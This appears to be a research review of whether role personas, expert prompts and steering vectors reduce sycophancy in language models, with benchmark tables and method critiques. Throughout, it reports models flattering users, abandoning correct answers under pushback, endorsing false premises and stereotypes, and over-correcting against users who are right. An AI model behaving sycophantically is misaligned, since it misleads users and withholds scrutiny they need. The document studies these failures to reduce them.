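# Simulated stakeholders, experts and devil's advocates as a remedy for sycophancy in language models

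## What is sycophancy, and how could a simulated persona reduce it?

Sycophancy in a language model is a tendency to agree with, flatter or give way to a user beyond what the evidence warrants. Much of the work on reducing it changes how developers train the model. Another proposal leaves the model unchanged but has it answer in the role, or persona, of someone a plan would affect, a specialist or an appointed devil's advocate. The hope is that the persona will bring reasons to disagree that a general-purpose assistant lacks.

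A clinic manager tells a model that she will move all appointment booking online next month and asks whether it is a good plan. A deferential reply calls it an excellent step, lists shorter phone queues among the benefits and offers to draft the announcement to patients. A useful reply also acknowledges that online booking could relieve the front desk, but it raises the questions of how many patients book by phone today, how someone without internet access would get an appointment, and what happens when a patient with chest pain picks the first free slot on Thursday. It might suggest keeping one phone line open. Everything in the deferential reply may be true, but the manager learns nothing from it that could change her decision, and she probably comes away surer of it.

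### What counts as sycophancy

The clinic reply shows the most familiar form, agreement with a stated opinion. In another form, the model drops a correct answer when the user objects without offering new evidence. A third form is flattery of the user's work. Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants in 2023 and found that feedback on the same text was warmer when users said they liked it and harsher when they did not, as El País' *Cuando la IA te da siempre la razón* recounts. Models also validate users' conduct. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and is told that they did what was right for them, which flatters the user even though it contradicts what they wrote.

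A model can also be sycophantic by staying silent. If the manager had asked only for help with the announcement, a model that wrote it without comment would have accepted her premise without examining it. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) lists this as a separate form and proposes a test that covers all the forms. A response is sycophantic only if the user has given a cue (a belief, a preference, a self-image), the response shifts toward that cue, and the shift reduces accuracy, scrutiny of premises, calibration or completeness. The deferential reply to the manager is incomplete.

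The last condition matters because agreement alone is not an error. If the manager had surveyed her patients and planned to keep the phones, "yes, good plan" might be the right answer. A model that learned to object regardless would over-correct, meaning it would disagree with users who are right. *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark that mixes prompts where the model should resist the user with prompts where the user deserves validation, shows a related problem. An instruction to be factual lowered every tested model's sycophancy failure rate, but it also raised every model's failure rate on the prompts that called for validation, from 5.5% to 41.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 0.9% to 25.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

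Experts still disagree about where warranted agreement ends and sycophancy begins. *Sycophancy as Material Failure under Pushback Loading* (2026) cites a survey by Ye and colleagues in which 94.3% of experts called AI sycophancy a problem, but they agreed poorly on whether particular cases were examples of it. The intraclass correlation of their single-case ratings was 0.184, where 1 means full agreement.

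### How training on approval can produce it

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually tune it on human judgements. People choose which of two responses they prefer, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the language model until its responses score well. If these people tend to prefer responses that side with the user, the reward model learns that preference and the tuning amplifies it.

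Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. Consider a prompt that contains a false belief, and let p be the share of the untuned model's responses that endorse it. For light tuning of strength β, the change in that share is approximately

β × p(1 − p) × (mean reward of endorsing responses − mean reward of correcting responses).

The sign depends only on the bracket. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the model already corrects the belief nearly every time, so tuning does little damage there. To see how often the bracket is positive, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 endorsing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt in a set and scored them with public reward models. The endorsing responses earned the higher average on roughly 30–40% of prompts, so the scores favored correction more often than not. When they then sampled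 several responses and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose with the number of samples on the prompts where endorsement scored higher and fell on the others.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively affirming, and began to withdraw it three days later. According to El País, the company's review linked the behavior to a combination of training changes, including a signal based on users' positive and negative ratings.

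Human raters may not be the main source of sycophancy, though. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded three large collections of human comparisons for how far each response validated the user. Raters preferred the more validating response only slightly more often than the less validating one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the preference was often strongest where the user was right. However, on invalid moral and interpersonal claims, voters in one collection, Chatbot Arena, favoured validation by 23.4 points. They also found a source of sycophancy that arises after training. Placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models.

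### Three ways to measure it

The simplest measure of sycophancy is the agreement rate. Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 two-option questions and says each time which option she favours. If the model picks her option 70 times, its agreement rate is 70%. That figure means little on its own, since the model might have picked many of those options anyway. If it picks them 55 times when she doesn't state her opinion, then stating it accounts for 15 percentage points of the agreement rate.

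A second measure is how often the model changes its answers under pushback. Say the model answers 80 of 100 factual questions correctly, and the researcher replies "I don't think that's right" to each answer. If 20 of the 80 correct answers become wrong, the rate is 25%. As a control, she can ask the questions again without pushing back. If 4 of the 80 become wrong this way, pushback accounts for 20 percentage points and instability for the other 5. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) applies such a control to eleven frontier models, pairing each conversation with one that differs only in the user's line. SycEval, a benchmark that *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses, counts changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right, which may be good corrections.

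The wording of the pushback complicates this measure. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a bare "are you sure?" flipped 46% of answers across ten models, and points out that each benchmark uses its own fixed script of pushback. Rates from different benchmarks are therefore hard to compare.

The third measure looks beneath the chosen answer to the probabilities behind it:

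log p(agreeing answer) − log p(honest answer).

If the model gives the agreeing answer a probability of 0.6 and the honest one 0.3, the difference in their log probabilities is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose a persona moves the probabilities to 0.5 and 0.4. The difference drops to 0.22, but the model still picks the agreeing answer, so its agreement rate doesn't change. The measure can therefore detect shifts that a user would never notice, which is useful to researchers but also a reason for caution about what they report. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) use it in *Playing Devil's Advocate* on philosophical questions, where "honest" can only mean the option that the user did not endorse. Before any intervention, the two models they studied, Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B, sided with the user 59.7% and 84% of the time.

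### How common it is in 2026

Current models differ widely in how sycophantic they are, and much depends on how hard the user pushes. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) had models check correct solutions to engineering problems despite mistaken pushback. On problems they had solved themselves, the proprietary models rejected the correct solution 12.4% of the time overall. The rate was 1.6% for Gemini 4 Argon and 25.5% for the older Gemini 3.1 Pro.

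Models are more likely to give in to a user the longer the argument goes on. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a second model plays a confidently mistaken user who makes a new argument every turn, for up to 25 turns. The table shows the percentage of 100 conversations in which each commercial model ended up asserting the user's false premise or stereotype as a general truth.

| Model | False premise, by turn 5 | False premise, by turn 25 | Stereotype, by turn 5 | Stereotype, by turn 25 |
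|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |

In the false-premise columns, each model has between two and eight conversations in which it never stated the correct position, so ignorance explains a little of this. Few real users argue for 25 turns, but many models give in sooner. Researchers at University College London challenged 15 models on climate science in a study for UNESCO, and all 15 eventually gave up established facts, according to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims*. In eight of ten cases where a model switched to a wrong answer, it did so at the first mild objection.

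Results are less uniform for ordinary requests for advice. Cheng and colleagues tested eleven models of the GPT-4o generation on posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models affirmed the poster's conduct in 51% of cases. БНТ Новини's *Когато изкуственият интелект се съгласява с нас дори когато грешим* reports that chatbots tested by researchers in Würzburg, also at least a year old, challenged dubious conduct in nine of ten cases, with the lapses in morally grey areas. Some of the gap may be due to how clearly the user's story revealed the wrongdoing.

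The best figures for real use come from a developer. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they did not. Anthropic relied on an automated grader, and its newer models did better. The clinic manager asks once and does not argue, so her case is closer to the 9% than to anything in the table. However, a grader may miss a reply that is polite and accurate but incomplete.

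### The personas and how to produce them

A stakeholder persona represents someone who would gain or lose by the decision, such as the clinic's receptionist or a patient who books by phone. An expert persona draws on specialist knowledge, as when a security engineer asks where the booking data will be stored. A devil's advocate argues against the favoured view regardless of their own beliefs. Research on human groups contrasts this role with authentic dissent, which comes from someone who really holds the opposing view. No simulated persona fully supplies authentic dissent, because the model has no stake of its own in the decision. A stakeholder persona at least imitates it, which a devil's advocate does not try to do.

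The usual way to set a persona is through the system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before the user's first message. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) tests both "You are a CFO" and "I am a CFO" on questions about the environment. The "you" version gives the model a persona, whereas the "I" version describes the user, which invites sycophancy. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) includes an instruction for a devil's advocate in a group chat about choosing a supplier. The model is supposed to open with some agreement, then gently question the current consensus without repeating earlier criticisms.

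A model can also play several roles in one reply. This takes only one call, but the model then writes each role's answer with the manager's opinion and the earlier roles' answers in its context. Separate calls avoid this by giving each persona its own context, which contains the plan but not the manager's opinion of it or the other answers. Several personas that answer the same question form a panel. *Who Sees the Risk?* (2025) uses a related method for AI products. It derives a list of stakeholders from a product description, has the model produce a risk profile for each, and then shows where the profiles conflict.

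A steering vector works without any written role. The developer records the model's internal activations while it plays, say, a skeptic, and subtracts the activations of the default assistant. The developer then adds the resulting direction v to the activations h during later conversations: h′ = h + αv. The coefficient α sets the strength of the steering. Kelkar and colleagues found that too large a value could reduce a model to repetitive loops.

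### Why a persona might help

Advocates of personas offer three reasons, and all three are hypotheses.

A persona could reduce sycophancy by giving the model an aim other than pleasing the user. This is plausible if the default assistant defers out of habit rather than because it lacks knowledge. SPINE offers some support. Where Tang and colleagues could read a model's written reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the cases they analysed in which the model gave in. However, a model with a persona may still defer to the user. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) examines this directly by giving a model one political role while the user signals another. Some personas can also make a model more sycophantic. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) used personas to induce sycophancy from warmth, approval-seeking or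 fear of conflict. The resulting replies looked much alike, but a role that corrects one of these motives may leave the others in place.

The next hypothesis is that a persona brings in considerations the user left out. The manager did not mention patients who book by phone, and a model speaking as one of them can hardly avoid the subject. Anthropic suspects that hearing only one side of a story makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral, which would make the missing perspective valuable. But this addresses the user's omissions more than the model's deference, and a plain question ("who would lose out?") might do the same without a persona.

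Personas may also reduce sycophancy by making users expect disagreement. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated sycophantic replies as higher in quality and trusted the models behind them more, so a model that objects without being asked risks lower ratings and less trust. A manager who has appointed a devil's advocate has asked for objections and should mind them less. But she may also discount them, because she knows the advocate would have objected to any plan, however good.

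The hypotheses predict different results. If a persona reduces sycophancy by giving the model a new aim, the persona should hold its position when the manager argues back. If it works by supplying missing considerations, the content of the first reply should improve, but the model may give way as often as before. If it works by giving the model permission to disagree, telling the ordinary assistant to criticise the plan should work about as well as any persona.

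## Does giving the model a role make it defer less?

The simplest way to test these hypotheses is to give one model one role and compare its answers to one user with and without the role. The model usually agrees with the user less when it has the role. This result doesn't show whether the model has become harder to sway or has only taken on opinions that clash with the user's, or whether a one-line instruction would have worked as well.

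### Most personas agree less than the default assistant

In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) had 13 small open-weight models play 275 personas, including a private equity partner who strips failing manufacturers of their assets and a therapist who helps victims of domestic abuse. Each persona responded to the same 4,950 opinions on 33 topics, from parenting to immigration, and each opinion came with an appeal such as "Don't you agree?" The model had to open its reply by agreeing, partially agreeing, partially disagreeing or disagreeing. A script scored the opening words 1 for agreement, 0 for disagreement and 0.5 for anything partial.

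The researchers expected more agreeable personas to side with the user more. They had the model rate each persona's agreeableness on a 40-item personality questionnaire covering trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy. In 9 of the 13 models, personas with higher ratings agreed with the user more. The correlation was strongest in Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.87.

In those same nine models, however, the average persona agreed less than the model did with no persona. The table shows the agreement scores for six of the 13 models. The last two columns split each model's personas at the median into a less agreeable and a more agreeable half.

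| Model | No persona | All personas | Less agreeable half | More agreeable half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

In Llama, the more and less agreeable halves of the personas differ by 0.08, while the difference between having a persona and having none is 0.31. Even the more agreeable half agreed less than the default assistant in all nine models, though a less agreeable persona is still a better choice.

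The largest effect size in Shah and colleagues' abstract needs correcting. The abstract reports a Cohen's d (a difference in standard deviations) of 2.33 between agreeable and disagreeable personas for SmolLM3 3B, but the paper's tables give 0.46 for that model and a maximum of 1.28, for OLMo 3 7B. Even the 1.28 corresponds to agreement scores of only 0.03 and 0.09, and it is that large because OLMo's personas differ so little from one another.

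Three models were exceptions. Gemma 3 1B agreed more when given a persona, and it also rated nearly all the characters as about equally agreeable, so it may not have grasped the roles well. Qwen 3 0.6B agreed with everything in every condition. GPT-OSS 20B is harder to explain, because a persona barely changed how often it agreed even though it was the largest model in the experiment and distinguished the characters clearly.

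The scoring also limits what can be concluded from the results. If a reply didn't open with one of the required phrases, the script searched for keywords anywhere in it. Shah and colleagues refer to a validation against manual annotations, but the appendix they cite for it contains only the scoring rules. They also place the personas that scored well below the default assistant in a "truthful zone", but the prompts concern matters of opinion, such as whether schools should abolish grades, so a lower score doesn't mean a more truthful answer.

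### A persona's own opinions can look like independence

The private equity partner may reject a user's view on grades because he likes grades. He would then agree less often with users who want to abolish them without being any harder to influence. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to present the same persona with users on both sides:

deference = (share endorsing a view when the user favours it) − (share endorsing it when the user opposes it).

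Suppose the default assistant endorses closing the clinic's phone line in 80% of conversations with a manager who favours closure and in 20% with a manager who opposes it. Its deference is the difference, 60 percentage points. Now suppose that giving it a patient persona lowers the two figures to 60% and 0%. It agrees less often with the manager who favours closure, but its deference is still 60 points.

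*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) shows that testing only one side of an opinion can be misleading. Llama 3 8B preferred books to movies, so it agreed 90% of the time with a user who thought books were better and disagreed about as often with a user who thought the reverse. Testing only the first user would have made this preference look like flattery. On cats and dogs, the same model agreed with whichever side the user took. Shah and colleagues describe no such pairs of opposite opinions, so we can't tell from their results how much of the drop in agreement came from the personas' own views.

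*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* suggests that a user could still sway a model a good deal after it has been given a role. Five models commented on 450 invented news events while playing a left-leaning, a centrist or a right-leaning American. The user disclosed a political identity, an opinion, both or neither. Three other models rated each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). To measure how far the user moved the model, the researchers took each comment's rating and subtracted the rating of the comment the model made in the same role when the user disclosed nothing.

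The role explained between 11% and 25% of the variance in ratings of where the comments stood politically, but at most 1.3% of the variance in how far the user moved them. When the model's role and the user's politics conflicted, their effects roughly added up. If a left-leaning role starts the model at −4 and a right-leaning user pulls it 5 points to the right, the comment ends up near +1. That reply is less conservative than the default assistant's would have been, but the user has moved it as far as they would have without the role.

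This is limited evidence against the idea that a new role gives the model an aim that displaces pleasing the user. The model wrote only one comment, never had to defend it, and was not instructed to resist the user. The automated ratings correlated only moderately with human ones (0.63 in a check of 100 replies). A political identity is also a weak test of a stakeholder persona, because a stakeholder has a particular interest in a particular decision.

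### Holding a position under pushback

A manager who dislikes the patient's objections may argue with them. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) tests how models respond to this kind of pushback. Its benchmark, SYCON-Bench, uses five-turn conversations and records the average number of turns before the model gives way. A score of 5 means it never does.

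In the debate part of the benchmark, the model receives a position on one of 100 topics, such as the sustainability of hydroelectric power. After every answer, the user replies "I do not agree with your argument" and asks for another short response. The user never gives a reason, so the model has no grounds for changing its position. In the stereotype part, the user asks a question that assumes that a prejudice is true. If the model objects, the user cites personal experience, then other people's experience, then a study or news story, and finally suggests that the trait is innate.

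Hong and colleagues compared several system prompts. One describes the model as an independent thinker who values honesty and critical reasoning. Another describes a man named Andrew in the same way and has the model answer as him, an idea from psychological research on people who talk to themselves in the third person. Andrew has no profession and no stake in the topic, and the description is the same, so comparing these two prompts isolates the effect of a named character. A further prompt has no character and is meant as a plain instruction against sycophancy.

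| Model | Debate: "you" | Debate: Andrew | Debate: plain instruction | Stereotypes: "you" | Stereotypes: Andrew | Stereotypes: plain instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.10 | 4.02 | 1.32 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.81 | 4.56 | 1.76 | 0.99 | 1.61 | 1.47 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.27 | 4.40 | 3.88 | 2.15 | 2.64 | 3.71 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.59 | 4.74 | 4.44 | 2.69 | 3.13 | 3.88 |
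| GPT-4o | 4.90 | 4.83 | 4.86 | 1.49 | 1.78 | 2.97 |
| o3-mini | 4.95 | 4.95 | 4.95 | 2.51 | 2.68 | 3.95 |

In the debates, 9 of the 11 models that Hong and colleagues tested this way held out longer with the Andrew persona than with the plain instruction. The weakest model, Qwen 2.5 7B, gave way after about one turn with the plain instruction but lasted four with the persona. GPT-4o and o3-mini held out for nearly all five turns with any prompt, so a persona had almost no room to improve their results.

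The order reversed on stereotypes, where the plain instruction did better than Andrew in 10 of the 11 models. A plausible reason is that in the debates the model only has to keep a position it already has, and playing a character with a name and a viewpoint may make that easier. With stereotypes, the model first has to notice that something is wrong with the question, and playing Andrew gives it no particular reason to check.

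The wording of the plain instruction is somewhat uncertain. In the appendix, its debate version is identical to the "you" prompt, even though their scores differ. The prompt that combines Andrew with the instruction includes a line about ignoring the user's opinions, which was probably in the plain version too. For stereotypes, the printed instruction is to focus on ethical reasoning, which is closer to a hint about the task than to a warning about sycophancy.

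SYCON-Bench also has 200 questions that contain a hidden factual error, each followed by four turns in which the user insists on it. These questions come closest to the case of the clinic manager, who assumes that her patients can book online. Neither Andrew nor the plain instruction made a reliable difference. Within each of the 11 models, scores under the four special prompts did not differ significantly. Ignorance of the facts explains only part of the failures. When Hong and colleagues asked models directly about premises they had failed to challenge, the models identified between 51% and 75% of them as false. Giving the models the role of a general-purpose independent thinker evidently did little to make them use that knowledge.

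### What a plain instruction achieves without a persona

A persona helped in the debates, but elsewhere much of the benefit seems available without one. Buchan tried three wordings on Llama 3 8B. The original was an instruction to be a friend having a casual conversation, share its genuine opinion and say whether it agreed with the user. On the topics where the model agreed with both of two opposite opinions when playing the friend, its average agreement was 93%. On the same topics, it was 5% with no role and 2% when the model played an expert giving an honest assessment.

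Removing the friend persona accounts for almost all of the drop in sycophancy, as the middle figure shows. Adding the expert persona could lower it by at most five more points, so comparing only the friend with the expert would greatly overstate the effect of expertise. However, the version without a role also drops the words "I think", so the prompt no longer identifies the statement as the user's opinion. Buchan also selected the topics for high agreement with the friend, which makes a drop under other wordings more likely.

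Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, measured the effect of an instruction when the user's opinion stays in the prompt, using nine open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Some prompts contained a statement that rested on an unsupported assumption, such as a complaint that a silent partner was taking the writer for granted. Others contained forum posts whose writers were in the wrong, according to the forum's members. Asking the model to judge independently lowered its agreement with the statements by about 20 percentage points, but lowered the share of verdicts in the forum writers' favour by only 4 points.

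Other wordings of the instruction worked about as well, lowering the two rates by 18 and 3 points. When users asked for reassurance, agreement with the statements rose by 22 points and favourable verdicts by 15. Huang and colleagues did not combine the instruction with the request for reassurance, so their results don't show whether it would still work when a user badly wants to hear that she is right. They didn't test a persona either, but a persona should have to do better than the instruction did, particularly on moral questions, where the instruction had little effect.

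These experiments give no general reason to prefer a persona to a plain instruction. Andrew has an advantage when the model must defend an assigned position, as a devil's advocate does. When the model had to notice a bad premise, the instruction worked better or nothing helped much. This pattern fits the hypothesis that a persona works partly by giving the model permission to disagree. The experiments provide much less evidence on whether personas bring in missing considerations, because they all score whether the model agrees with the user or challenges a flaw, not whether it mentions something the user forgot, such as the patients who book by phone.

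### Steering the model toward a role

A written persona changes several things at once, including the wording of the prompt and the opinions the model attributes to the character. Steering the model with a vector leaves the prompt unchanged. Kelkar and colleagues tested vectors for a skeptic, a judge and a devil's advocate, taken from a public library of roles whose creators did not have sycophancy in mind. The creators had computed each vector only from answers that fit the role and scaled it to a length of 1.

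Kelkar and colleagues multiplied the vector by the strength α and added it at every position in the text, but only at one layer near the middle of the model. That layer was the 22nd of 46 in Gemma and the 32nd of 64 in Qwen. They tried several values of α on half of the questions, then tested the best one on a set in which at least 85% of the questions were new. For the three roles, the best α was 2,000 in Gemma and 200 in Qwen, whose activations at that layer are smaller.

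Each of the 300 philosophical questions came with the user's opinion and two possible answers. For comparison, Kelkar and colleagues also built a vector specifically to counter sycophancy, using about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. The table shows how much each vector changed the difference in log probability between the answer that agrees with the user and the other answer, and the agreement rate in percentage points.

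| Vector | Gemma: log probability | Gemma: agreement rate | Qwen: log probability | Qwen: agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built against sycophancy | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Devil's advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Random (average of ten) | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |

Kelkar and colleagues emphasise the log-probability results, in which the three roles achieved on average 68% of the purpose-built vector's effect in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. The roles also lowered the agreement rate by an average of 9.2 points in Gemma, slightly more than the vector's 8.9, but by only 13.0 points in Qwen, against the vector's 20.9. The judge role accounts for much of the shortfall in Qwen, because it made the model considerably less inclined to agree but seldom enough to change the chosen answer.

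The random vectors are there to check whether any push of the same size would reduce sycophancy. In Gemma it would not, since each role's effect lies at least 2.5 standard deviations beyond the random average. In Qwen the random vectors also reduced sycophancy, and their effects varied so much that the roles' effects lie only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the average. Part of Qwen's improvement may therefore come from disturbing the model rather than from the role. Gemma's agreement rate fell to roughly 50%, as one would expect if the user's opinion no longer mattered. But a model that always picked the first answer would also score 50%, because every question appears in both orders, and Gemma has a strong bias towards the first answer.

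A role's name did not reliably predict how steering toward it would affect sycophancy. Steering Gemma toward a scientist or a contrarian reduced sycophancy, but Qwen became less sycophantic when steered away from these roles, so Kelkar and colleagues left both roles out of their averages. Steering Gemma toward a peacekeeper, a pacifist or a collaborator did not reliably make it more sycophantic. A developer who picks a contrarian vector because it sounds suitable could make a model more sycophantic, and would have to test each role on each model.

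### Less agreement can be over-correction

Many of these measures don't penalize over-correction. A persona that objected to everything would get the best possible score in Shah and colleagues' tests, in Huang and colleagues' tests and in the SYCON-Bench debates. An experiment also needs cases where the user is right to rule out over-correction.

Kelkar and colleagues ran a small check of this kind, giving the steered Qwen eight true and eight false factual claims. With the skeptic or judge vector, it gave the correct fact for all 16, as it did without steering. With the devil's advocate vector, it did so for 13, and the other three replies were unclear. These results are reassuring, but with only 16 claims, even a perfect score is compatible with an error rate of up to about 17%, assuming the claims were a random sample. An AI reviewer graded the replies, often from truncated text, and knew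 which vector had produced each one. The claims also concerned easy questions, such as whether water is a chemical element, so they are weak evidence of how the steered model would respond to a user who is right about a difficult one.

The check also showed that keyword scoring can undercount correct replies. An earlier script had counted only 12 for the unsteered model and 9 for the purpose-built vector because it missed correct replies that were oddly phrased, including one that plainly agreed that two plus two is four. The structured format that Shah and colleagues required should reduce such errors, but a manual check is still needed.

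Buchan tested for over-correction more systematically, with users arguing each side of 25 topics, from tea and coffee to the shape of the Earth. He built a steering vector by subtracting Llama 3 8B's average activations before agreeing from those before disagreeing, and added it while the model talked with users as a casual friend. On topics where the model had agreed with both sides, agreement fell by 89%. Agreement also fell when users correctly stated well-established facts, by 14% among the statements the model had almost always accepted before. The steered model was less likely to confirm that the Earth is round or that the moon landing took place.

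So the vector reduced agreement in general, but sycophantic agreement fell far more easily than acceptance of correct facts. The vector had a larger effect on topics where the model had more readily agreed with both sides, with a correlation of 0.88 across the 25 topics and 0.84 across 12 new ones. At half the strength, agreement on the sycophantic topics was down to 33%, while the model still accepted 78% of the correct facts. A developer could plot these results at different strengths to choose how much lost accuracy to tolerate, but every setting Buchan tried involved this trade-off.

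The harm from steering also depended on the prompt. The weaker setting lowered agreement with correct facts by only 3% with the casual friend prompt, but from 100% to 70% with the neutral prompt. This is a problem for leaving steering on all the time, because it did the most harm where the model had almost no sycophancy to correct. With the neutral prompt and no steering, the model already behaved as desired, rejecting both sides of the matters of taste and accepting every correct fact.

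Buchan also found that the model's activations differ between agreeing out of deference and agreeing with a fact. The steering vector overlaps about equally with both patterns, so steering with it can't target deference alone. A more precise intervention, perhaps on individual components of the model, might. Role vectors could also do this, since Kelkar and colleagues' role vectors point in a very different direction from their purpose-built vector. The results on the 16 factual claims are consistent with this possibility, but 16 claims are too few to establish it. Buchan's results come from one small model, and his vector had much less effect on Mistral 7B, where agreement on the sycophantic topics fell only from 96% to 85%.

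FIGS found that written instructions can also over-correct when users deserve validation, and written roles may do the same. A test of this for a persona such as the patient who books by phone would include a manager who has already arranged to keep the phone line. A useful persona would then drop its objection about phone booking.

### How far the results apply to current models

None of these role experiments covers a frontier model from 2026. Shah and colleagues tested models with at most 20 billion parameters, and Kelkar and colleagues steered models from 2024 and 2025. The most capable models in SYCON-Bench were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o3-mini. The political study tested some models from 2026, such as Kimi K2.5 and Gemma 4 31B, but it gave roles only to five models from 2024 and 2025.

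These results may not extend to current models or longer conversations. Personas helped weak models most, and the better models in SYCON-Bench had little room to improve in the debates, so a current model might not need a persona to hold a position for five turns. But several 2026 models still gave in during SPINE's longer conversations, and the Andrew persona was never tested for 25 turns against a user who kept producing new arguments.

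## What does a domain-expert persona add?

Unlike Andrew in the SYCON-Bench debates, a security engineer persona reviewing the clinic's booking plan claims specialist knowledge. The expert label might change the model's knowledge, its focus, or how firmly it maintains a position. The evidence is strongest for a change in focus, and there is little sign that the label adds knowledge.

### The label adds no knowledge

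A persona prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't supply a fact the model never learned. It could still help the model recall or apply what it did learn, but most experiments find no such benefit. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) cites earlier work by Zheng and colleagues that found no reliable benefit across 162 roles. A 2025 report by Basil and colleagues at the Wharton Generative AI Labs similarly concluded that expert personas don't improve factual accuracy.

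In Hu and colleagues' own experiments, personas made performance worse. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, accuracy was 71.6% with no persona, 68.0% with a minimal expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. They also asked Mistral 7B for the probability that two dice total at least 3. Without a persona, the model correctly answered 35/36. With a mathematician persona, its answer put the number of outcomes that total less than 3 at nine, when there is only one. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona puts the model in an instruction-following mode that interferes with recall. This is a guess, but it fits their finding that longer personas lowered MMLU accuracy more.

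The choice of expert sometimes made no difference. In two models trained on the output of the reasoning model R1, every persona raised scores on reasoning, coding and science questions, whatever its field. For example, a persona written for creative writing helped with code. Hu and colleagues attribute the gain to the extra text in the prompt, which seems to trigger longer reasoning.

An expert persona also made almost no difference to accuracy on open-ended questions. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini on 1,140 questions, and a second model graded the answers from 1 to 5. Accuracy averaged 4.054 without a persona and 4.052 when the prompt included a line such as "You are an expert economist".

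The main exception comes from medicine. In *The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), five clinical models decided whether patients should stay at home, book a routine appointment or seek emergency care. The cases were 1,466 emergency-department patients with a suspected stroke or mini-stroke and 201 people with everyday symptoms. When the models played an emergency physician or nurse, their accuracy rose by up to about 20 percentage points on the emergency cases but often fell by about 10 points on the everyday ones.

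Better medical knowledge should have helped with both groups. A simpler explanation is that the persona made the models quicker to suspect an emergency, which helps when most patients are seriously ill and hurts when most are not. The clinic manager could use such a persona to look for emergencies that online booking would miss, but it would be unreliable for judging whether most patients can safely book for themselves.

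### It changes what the model pays attention to

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, took real requests in which users had given a chatbot a role and made a second version of each without the role. Eight models answered both versions, and a simulated user continued each conversation for three to five turns. A grader model used the same checklist for both versions of a task. The checklist was written from the request without the role, so that responses couldn't earn points just for sounding like an expert. Its items on expert depth covered priorities, trade-offs and edge cases.

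The table shows how the role changed six of the models' scores, in percentage points. Grounding means that the prompt or conversation supports specific claims, such as statistics and citations. A program checked whether the models followed explicit instructions, such as a word limit or a banned word.

| Model | Expert depth | Grounding | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | +19.8 | −2.5 | −24.5 |
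| Qwen 3.5 397B | +19.3 | −0.7 | −28.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | −1.6 | −29.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +0.9 | −20.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | −0.8 | −30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −1.0 | −17.0 |

The depth scores are fairly trustworthy. The main grader was itself a Qwen model, but the gain remained when graders from three other families rescored 200 pairs and when Ji and colleagues controlled for length. Three human annotators also largely agreed with the grader on depth. However, the gain was far from universal, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had none. Scores for factual correctness also rose in most models, but whether they rose or fell depended on the grader, so these scores don't overturn the results on knowledge.

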